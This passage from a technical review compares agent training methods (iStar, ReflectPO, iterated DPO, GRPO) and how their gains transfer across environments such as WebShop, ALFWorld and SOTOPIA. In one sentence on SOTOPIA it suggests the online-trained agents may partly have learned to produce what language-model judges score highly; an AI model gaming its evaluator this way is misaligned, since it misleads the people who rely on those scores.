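Training can also collapse. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on multi-step question answering in which badly formatted outputs became so common that every attempt received the same penalty of −2. All the advantages were then zero, so the model could not recover. *RTPO* (2026) describes instability caused by a mismatch in histories. Agents often act on a shortened history to save computation, but training recalculates the probabilities of their actions using the full history, so the update applies to a slightly different decision from the one the agent made.

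### iStar: DPO as a source of step rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, put DPO to work inside online training. Their method, iStar, pairs better and worse runs from each new batch and trains a second model on them with DPO for whole trajectories. The reference policy is the latest snapshot of the agent, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The second model, $\pi_\phi$, never acts in the environment. It provides a reward for each of the agent's actions:

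$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

An action earns a positive reward if training on the pairs made it more likely. Such rewards can distinguish good steps from bad ones at the optimum, by the telescoping argument. iStar normalises the step rewards within each group and adds them to the advantage of the whole run.

On WebShop, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 21.5% of the time before training, 80.1% after GRPO and 77.4% after RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. Adding iStar to RLOO raised RLOO's success rate to 86.5%. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the task impossible, adding iStar raised it from 86.3% to 91.7%. These averages over three seeds are somewhat high because Liu and colleagues report the best validation score from each training run.

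The offline methods gained far less on WebShop. Hierarchical Preference Learning raised the success rate of a Qwen2.5 model of the same size by only 3.4 points over SFT. The scores aren't directly comparable, partly because of how Liu and colleagues choose the score they report, but a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in evaluation alone. Liu and colleagues also ran far more attempts, with 128 per update for 200 updates, or 25,600 in total, while ETO collects at most 1,938 per round on WebShop.

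They also compared offline and online training in SOTOPIA's simulated conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B. Scores from 0 to 10 measure how fully the agent achieved its goal in conversation with itself.

| Training | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then offline DPO | 6.40 | 8.29 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 6.68 | 8.46 |
| GRPO | 7.92 | 9.12 |
| GRPO with iStar | 8.06 | 9.20 |

On the hard scenarios, gathering DPO's pairs online added 0.28 points, and replacing online DPO with GRPO added another 1.24. Online DPO and GRPO both train on the agent's own conversations, so covariate shift can't explain the 1.24-point gain. Better offline pairs can make up for the 0.28-point gain. SDPO, which trains on matching segments of conversations, had scored 8.56 over all scenarios with the same base model, slightly above online DPO. A language model judges the conversations in both training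 and testing, so the online methods may partly have learned to produce what such judges score highly.

iStar's own contribution here is modest. Liu and colleagues describe its gains over GRPO on hard scenarios as 14% in conversation with itself and 48% with GPT-4o as the partner, but these are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points. In relative terms they are about 2% and 7%.

### ReflectPO: practising recovery

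Ordinary online training puts an agent in the states that follow its mistakes, but the agent learns to recover only if some of its attempts from those states happen to succeed. Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, makes such successes more common. It first collects ordinary runs and looks for two signs of trouble. One is a point where runs with the same history took different actions and ended with different rewards. The other is a loop, in which the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same replies.

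A stronger model then writes a hint about what to reconsider. ReflectPO restores the environment to a saved point after the questionable actions, adds the hint to the agent's context and lets the agent finish the task. If this recovery run earns a higher reward than the original, training makes all the new actions in it more likely. The update leaves the hint out of the context, so the agent learns to take those actions without it. In effect, each recovery run and the original run form a preference pair that starts in the middle of a failing attempt.

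Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 39.6% overall on the two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench. It scored 39.9% after GRPO, 41.3% after Reinforce++ (the algorithm ReflectPO builds on) and 45.4% after ReflectPO. ReflectPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 33.2% to 36.6%.

ReflectPO also changes how credit is divided among actions, so the ablations test that change separately. It alone raised Reinforce++ from 41.3% to 43.2%, and the recovery runs added the other 2.1 points. On τ²-Bench, the new credit assignment lowered the score from 35.1% to 32.7%, and adding the recovery runs raised it to 37.4%. These results are some of the best evidence that practice in an agent's own failing states helps. But the agent became only slightly better at correcting its errors, and it also made fewer of them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better decisions in general, which the hints could also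 teach.

### Iterated DPO

Iterated DPO lies between offline and online training. It samples new responses from the current model, labels them, trains on the resulting pairs and repeats. ETO does this in a limited way, since each round collects new attempts by the agent but reuses the same expert trajectories.

The important variable is how often the training data are renewed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and chat, and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generated the training data. On the mathematics test Math500, the model scored 47.4% before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. All the methods that renewed their data scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, whether they did so after every update, as online DPO and GRPO did, or only every 100 updates. In chat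 comparisons judged by GPT-4, the win rate was 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates, 83.1% with a refresh after every update, and 75.2% with GRPO.

This suggests that agents may get most of the benefit of online training without continuous interaction. It also complicates the argument from covariate shift. These tasks call for a single response, so apart from drift within a text, no earlier action has led the model into an unfamiliar situation. If fresh data still helps this much, a higher score for an online agent doesn't show that fewer errors accumulated between its steps.

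Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute much of iterated DPO's advantage to its separate preference model rather than to fresh data. Iterated DPO usually trains this model on the original pairs and uses it to label the new responses. In a controlled test with small chat models, the preference model judged responses more accurately than the implicit rewards of a DPO policy trained on the same data.

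Zhang and colleagues then combined offline DPO with the explicit model, without generating any new responses. Their method, DP3O, replaces the all-or-nothing preference labels with a blend of those labels and the explicit model's probabilities. The average win rate was 63.3% with offline DPO, 68.0% with DP3O and 72.7% after three rounds of iterated DPO; training took 0.9, 1.6 and 2.7 hours respectively. The explicit model therefore accounts for about half of the gap between offline and iterated DPO. This fits their description of it as "a key factor" better than their claim that DP3O performs comparably to iterated DPO. They accept that training on the language model's own responses probably matters too.

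Relying on a learned judge is also risky. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels, iterated DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO, because new rounds kept training on the judge's mistakes. How far this applies to agents depends on where their labels come from. WebShop calculates the reward by a fixed rule, so it needs no learned judge, and if further rounds help there, an explicit reward model can't be the reason. A research agent whose answers are scored by another language model is much closer to the chat experiments.

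### When fixed data is enough

Offline training has matched online training in a few direct comparisons. Chen and Yuille's method, Agentic-DPO, did about as well as GRPO on τ-bench, and Zhou and colleagues' research agent, OffSeeker, did about as well as an online-trained agent of the same size. Both offline methods started from demonstrations by stronger models. These demonstrations contain good actions that a weak agent might need thousands of attempts to discover, so a small fixed data set can help more than a large amount of unsuccessful practice.

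Online practice helps more when the demonstrations omit situations that the agent often gets into. DPO gives the agent no examples of how to leave a loop that is missing from its training trajectories, and its preference pairs become less relevant as training changes which mistakes the agent makes. Expert corrections and ReflectPO address this more directly than plain GRPO because they supply good actions in the states where the agent fails, whereas with GRPO the agent has to find those actions itself.

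These methods also need an environment in which a failed attempt does no lasting harm, and ReflectPO must be able to restore that environment to an earlier state. A simulated shop or a copy of a code repository meets both requirements, but a live customer-service system doesn't, because reloading a saved state can't take back a refund sent to a real customer. Developers of such systems would have to build a simulator or make do with recorded data, and a simulator helps only if its responses to the agent's mistakes resemble the real ones.

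## How far the gains carry over to new tasks and environments

Most of the gains described so far were measured in the environment where the agent was trained, or a very similar one. In ordinary use, an agent will encounter tools, websites and problems that its training data didn't include. Testing it on these also helps to explain why its scores rose, because noticing a failed action and trying another should help in any environment, while knowing where WebShop puts its product options helps only in WebShop.

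A test can be new to an agent in several ways:

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The simulator, its actions and its rules | ScienceWorld's unseen tasks |
| The names, order or format of the tools | The right decision | Altered StableToolBench tasks |
| The website | The three operations: click, type and select | Mind2Web's new websites |
| The benchmark | The general kind of task | Training on one collection of tool calls, testing on another |
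| The environment | Only the model and the loop it runs in | Training in a shop, testing in a household |

Each row generally involves a bigger change than the one above, but the order is only rough. For example, training an agent to search for facts also helps it with shopping tasks.

A simple measure of transfer is the gain on new tasks divided by the gain on familiar ones. If training raises success from 40% to 60% on familiar tasks and from 40% to 45% on new ones, a quarter of the gain carries over. This share can be misleading if the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, and it depends heavily on the baseline.

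### New tasks in the same simulator

Shi and colleagues tested agents on both sets of ScienceWorld tasks after training Llama-2 on clean pairs. The table shows average rewards.

| ScienceWorld tasks | SFT | ETO | DMPO | ETO's gain over SFT | DMPO's gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.568 | 0.685 | 0.724 | 0.117 | 0.156 |
| Unseen | 0.560 | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.051 | 0.057 |

About 37% of DMPO's gain and 44% of ETO's carried over to the unseen tasks. DMPO led ETO by 0.039 on the seen tasks but only 0.006 on the unseen ones, so whatever gave it the advantage hardly helped there.

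The unseen tasks don't seem much harder in themselves. GPT-4, which had no training on either set, scored 0.648 on the seen tasks and 0.644 on the unseen ones. The trained agents therefore probably score lower on the unseen tasks because those tasks are less like the ones they trained on.

Song and colleagues' original ETO results show the opposite pattern. With the same base model and tasks, ETO gained 0.064 over SFT on seen tasks and 0.120 on unseen ones. Most of the disagreement comes from the SFT agents, which did much worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones in Song and colleagues' study but scored about the same on both in Shi and colleagues'. The results after preference training are closer, with ETO scoring lower on unseen tasks in both studies, by 0.088 and 0.074. We can therefore be fairly confident that preference training helped on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, but not that it helped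 less there than on seen ones.

ALFWorld's unseen set is a weak test of generalisation. After DMPO training on noisy pairs, Mistral scored 0.742 on the seen tasks and 0.888 on the unseen ones. Plain DPO scored almost the same, at 0.745 and 0.883. Shi and colleagues give no SFT scores for this setting, so these figures don't show how much either method improved the model.

Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B also did better on unseen tasks before any training, completing 45.5% of them and 38.6% of seen ones. The unseen tasks aren't easier for every model, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 4 to 6 points worse on them. But only the room layouts are new, and they seem to make little difference to a trained agent's performance.

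On ALFWorld, the gains were not consistently smaller on unseen tasks than on seen ones. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ETO gained 5.0 points over SFT on seen tasks and 4.2 on unseen ones. The version of Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) that uses GPT-4o to divide trajectories gained 15.0 and 10.5 points with the same model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this version gained 11.9 points on seen tasks and 16.2 on unseen ones.

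In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the tasks in five environments into easy and hard groups, based on how well Qwen2.5-7B did on them before GRPO training. They then trained the model with GRPO on one group and tested it on both. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a gridworld).

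Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks gave 94% of the gain. The share was about the same in ALFWorld and BabyAI, but lower in TextCraft (76%) and SearchQA (64%). Much of what an agent learns in an environment therefore applies to all the tasks in it.

Training also shortened the attempts. In BabyAI, a three-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 turns per attempt to 4.2 after training on easy tasks. Shorter attempts leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake. Part of this drop may reflect fewer failures, though, since an agent that never finds the solution tends to continue until the turn limit.

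### Renamed and rearranged tools

Chen and Yuille altered StableToolBench in nine ways that leave the right decision unchanged. Two of these, renaming the tools and changing the prompt format, resemble the renderings that Agentic-DPO uses in training. The other seven, which are absent from training, are renaming the arguments, reordering them, giving tools aliases, removing descriptions, adding irrelevant tools, padding the prompt, and moving the relevant information within it. The table gives the accuracy of a two-billion-parameter model.

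| Training | Original tasks | Two related alterations | Seven other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 89.6% | 86.9% |

Agentic-DPO's gain over SFT was 33.8 points on the original tasks and 34.6 points under the seven other alterations, so all of it carried over. Aliases and renamed arguments are similar to renamed tools, but excluding them lowers Agentic-DPO's score across the seven alterations only from 86.9% to 86.7%. The hardest alteration added five irrelevant tools to the prompt, and the agent still scored 84.5%.

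How much of this gain comes from the preference pairs is much less clear. Comparing Agentic-DPO with SFT with several renderings would isolate their effect, but Chen and Yuille give two very different scores for this SFT baseline on altered tasks. It scored 81.1% in their main results, 4.4 points below Agentic-DPO, but averaged about 61% in their breakdown by type of alteration, 26 points below. The scores in the breakdown varied by 22 to 25 points between random seeds, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong, and the 4.4-point advantage is the safer estimate.

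The renderings contributed most of the robustness. When Chen and Yuille removed them and kept the preference training, the model scored 88.0% on the original tasks but 76.6% on the altered ones. Preference training had improved the model's decisions, but they depended partly on the familiar presentation.

An agent can be far more fragile than this. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of Agent-FLAN, whose SFT data included ALFWorld. It could handle an ALFWorld task with the usual prompt, but failed when they changed only the order of the action descriptions in the prompt.

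### New websites

Mind2Web has separate test sets for new tasks on familiar websites, tasks on new websites, and tasks in new domains, so it could show how quickly an agent's gains shrink as the sites become less familiar. But Chen and Yuille report only the average over the three sets. For the nine-billion-parameter model, that average rose from 45.6% of steps correct after SFT to 64.4% after Agentic-DPO.

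Some of the improvement almost certainly reached new websites, although it could have been much smaller there than on familiar ones. Agentic-DPO raised the average score across the three test sets by 18.8 points. Suppose the sets count equally and the SFT model scored 45.6% on familiar websites. A perfect score on those websites, with no change elsewhere, would have raised the average by only 18.1 points. If each task counts equally instead, familiar websites make up less than a fifth of the test and could explain even less of the gain.

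Only the page content is new, since on every site the agent chooses from a list of page elements and applies one of the same three operations. An average over single decisions also can't show whether the agent would complete whole tasks on a new site.

### Another benchmark of the same kind

For a harder test, Chen and Yuille trained a nine-billion-parameter model on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use conversations, then tested it, without further training, on two parts of BFCL-v3. One part, "Live", contains functions and requests contributed by users.

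| Training | Non-Live | Live |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 56.1% |
| SFT | 81.9% | 51.5% |
| Agentic-DPO | 84.2% | 57.2% |

Agentic-DPO scored 5.6 points higher than SFT on the Live part, but only 1.1 points higher than the untrained model. About four fifths of the apparent improvement therefore only recovered what SFT had lost. Chen and Yuille don't report how much these scores vary between seeds, so the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance.

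The gain was much larger on a familiar test. On StableToolBench, where the training data came from the same family of tools, Agentic-DPO raised the score of a model of the same size by 28.9 points over the untrained version. The two results come from different training sets, so they can't show exactly how much of the gain carries over to a new benchmark, but very little seems to. The Live and Non-Live scores leave out BFCL-v3's multi-turn part, which Li and Cai used to count errors and recoveries. Those scores therefore provide little evidence about mistakes that build up over many steps.

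The research agent OffSeeker is a second case. Zhou and colleagues trained it on generated questions and tested it on six existing benchmarks, and DPO slightly raised its score on all six. They emphasise the 2.1-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions require different reasoning from ordinary web searches, and conclude that the model had learned general problem-solving strategies.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Zhou and colleagues give no score for the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same tools, and it might already have answered many of these questions. The agent also has the same four tools on every benchmark. The results do support the narrower claim that DPO's small gains weren't confined to the questions Zhou and colleagues had generated.

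### Learning to correct mistakes in invented environments

An agent trained with SFT on a few environments can fail at almost every task in a new one. Fu and colleagues compared several agents based on Llama-3-8B in five environments, including PDDL (planning puzzles) and Jericho (text adventure games). The table gives success rates in percent, and an asterisk marks results from an environment the agent had trained in.

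| Agent | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2* | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentGym | 61.9* | 47.3* | 18.9* | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Agent-FLAN completed two thirds of the tasks in ALFWorld but almost none in ScienceWorld, although both involve moving between rooms and handling objects. Fu and colleagues found that in new environments, similar existing agents made formatting errors, reasoned illogically and repeated the same wrong action even when feedback showed it had failed. Unfamiliar environments thus seem to make agents commit more initial mistakes and respond to them less well.

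Fu and colleagues' method, AgentRefine, tries to teach a model to correct its mistakes. GPT-4o invents an environment, a task and a set of actions based on a short description of a person. It then plays both the game master and the player, and the player must make and correct at least two mistakes before finishing the task. A program checks that the actions are valid. During SFT, the turns containing mistakes stay in the history, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

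AgentRefine was not trained in any of the five test environments, and outside ALFWorld it clearly beat Agent-FLAN. The absolute numbers are small, though: the Jericho scores are consistent with a test of 20 games, of which AgentRefine would have finished two.

With training sets of 8,000 examples, removing the mistakes and corrections from the data lowered success from 21.7% to 11.7% on PDDL and from 37.1% to 30.4% on BabyAI, but made little difference on ALFWorld. This is fairly good evidence that practice at correcting mistakes helps in environments an agent has never seen. Training the model to produce the mistakes as well as the corrections lowered its scores in four of the five environments, including from 48.5% to 29.9% on ALFWorld.

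The table doesn't show that agent training improved on the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues mostly started from the base model, which lacks the Instruct version's extensive further training. At 70 billion parameters, the Instruct version did at least as well as AgentRefine in all five environments, and much better in ScienceWorld (42.2% against 17.7%). A developer who can start from a strong general model may gain little from this kind of SFT, and could end up with a worse model.

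### Online training in one environment, testing in others

Online training produces much larger gains, but those gains also depend on where the agent trained. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a software framework for online training that covers web navigation, web research, games, household tasks and science experiments. One of its training methods starts with short attempts and gradually lengthens them, because agents can become unstable if they train on long attempts from the start. Xi, Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 33.65 points for models such as Qwen2.5-7B, enough to match or beat some commercial models. That average covers the framework's own kinds of task, so it doesn't measure how well training on one kind prepares an agent for another.

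The 2026 study by Xi, Guo and colleagues used this framework to find out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in all five:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
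| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the score rose by 41.5 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in other environments, so about 8% of the gain carried over. With a three-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. More than half of the larger model's total gain in unfamiliar environments came from BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. In the other four environments, training elsewhere added an average of 1.7 points.

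The averages hide big differences between pairs of environments. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the SearchQA agent had learned to search for the key details and pick out relevant information from the results.

Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that the agent had come to rely on BabyAI's list of valid actions and performed badly without one. The same reliance had made it more accurate in BabyAI.

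The ability to recover from failed actions didn't transfer reliably either. In one example, an agent trained in SearchQA and another trained in ALFWorld both failed with their first search for the same question. The SearchQA agent made its queries more specific until it succeeded. The ALFWorld agent kept sending nearly identical queries, got the same results and failed, even though it completed 92% of household tasks after its ALFWorld training. This is only one case, but it suggests that an agent can learn to recover from failed actions in one environment without learning to do so in general.

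The causes of failure changed too. GPT-5-mini sorted the failed attempts by type. In WebShop, inconsistencies about the state of the task made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often such errors happened per step.

### When training elsewhere lowers the score

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed iStar, found losses, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments, including the puzzle Sokoban. Before GRPO, they trained the model with SFT on expert trajectories from ScienceWorld and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

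| Trained with GRPO in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores in unfamiliar environments are lower than before GRPO, by about 4 points on average. (For WebShop after training in ALFWorld, Liu, Guan and colleagues give 30.5% in one place and 17.8% in another, but both are losses.)

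The different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Xi and colleagues began with a model that had not been specifically trained in any of the environments, so it had little environment-specific skill to lose. Liu and Guan's model had already been trained in three of the four, and some of its later decline may come from losing skills it learned there. The studies also used different base models, and Xi and colleagues' scores for WebShop and BabyAI include partial rewards.

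Liu, Guan and colleagues also ran the experiment without the SFT stage, giving the model only a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop beforehand. The comparison is relevant to preference training, which nearly always starts with SFT. The SFT stage reduced forgetting in the environments it covered. After GRPO in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with the SFT stage and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. In Sokoban, which the SFT stage didn't cover, it made forgetting worse. After GRPO in WebShop, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the SFT stage but barely changed without it (12.5% to 12.8%). SFT on a narrow set of tasks may therefore make an agent more likely to lose its other abilities in later training.

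Liu, Guan and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that limit the drop in scores in other environments. Training in ScienceWorld lowered those scores the least, by 2.2 points on average, and training in ALFWorld lowered them the most, by 6.7 points. They suggest that the drop is smaller when the training environment gives long descriptions and requires long plans, but acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this. Their measure of planning is also crude, since it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. By that measure, tasks averaged 43.5 steps in ScienceWorld and 42.0 in ALFWorld, so plan length hardly explains why the drops differ.

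Their experiment with added text is more convincing because it changes only the descriptions. In half of the training attempts, they inserted irrelevant details into what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. With these details, the WebShop-trained agent's average success in the other three environments rose from 13.3% to 17.7%, just below the 18.0% measured before GRPO. For agents trained in ALFWorld and Sokoban, the average rose by just over one point and also stayed below its level before GRPO. Agentic-DPO's renderings are based on a similar idea.

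None of these cross-environment comparisons includes an agent trained on preferences. Xi, Guo and colleagues and Liu, Guan and colleagues used GRPO, and Fu and colleagues used SFT. *AgentGym-RL* can also run DPO, but its main result comes from online training. DPO might transfer better because its reference policy discourages large changes, which should protect existing abilities, or worse because it usually follows SFT on a narrow set of tasks and its preferred texts often come from another model. Liu, Guan and colleagues cite earlier work on single-turn tasks in which reinforcement learning preserved performance in other domains better than SFT did, but that comparison doesn't settle how well DPO would do.

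### What else the training changes

An agent can learn a second environment without forgetting much of the first. Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train agents in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs of five environments. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained there alone, and its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, though forgetting was greater in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

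Those results cover environments in which the agent had trained. Further training could still lower its scores in other environments. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but further training in BabyAI lowered that to 23.0. The order of training also mattered, as an agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order. If a developer knows where an agent will work, training it there is far more reliable than counting on transfer from other environments.

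Developers commonly mix in other data as a precaution. Fu and colleagues report that earlier agent developers, including Agent-FLAN's, added general conversations to their training data after finding that agent data alone made agents worse at unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues added some tasks other than web search to OffSeeker's SFT data, partly to keep the model able to use its code tool.

Training may also affect how carefully an agent checks its work. In every setting that Xi and colleagues examined, more than 10% of failures involved what they call confirmation bias, in which the agent settles on an answer and ignores evidence against it. They suggest that training makes agents overconfident. However, they compare familiar environments with unfamiliar ones, and to show that training is the cause they would also need to count these failures in the untrained model.

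Preference training can also change refusals unintentionally, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment with chat data. Pairs of shopping or household trajectories don't include unsafe requests, so training on them could affect refusals only indirectly, by changing parameters that all the model's behaviour shares. A developer can check for this by giving the model the same unsafe requests before SFT, after SFT and after preference training. The score before SFT is essential because preference training can look beneficial when it has mainly repaired damage from SFT, as on BFCL-v3.
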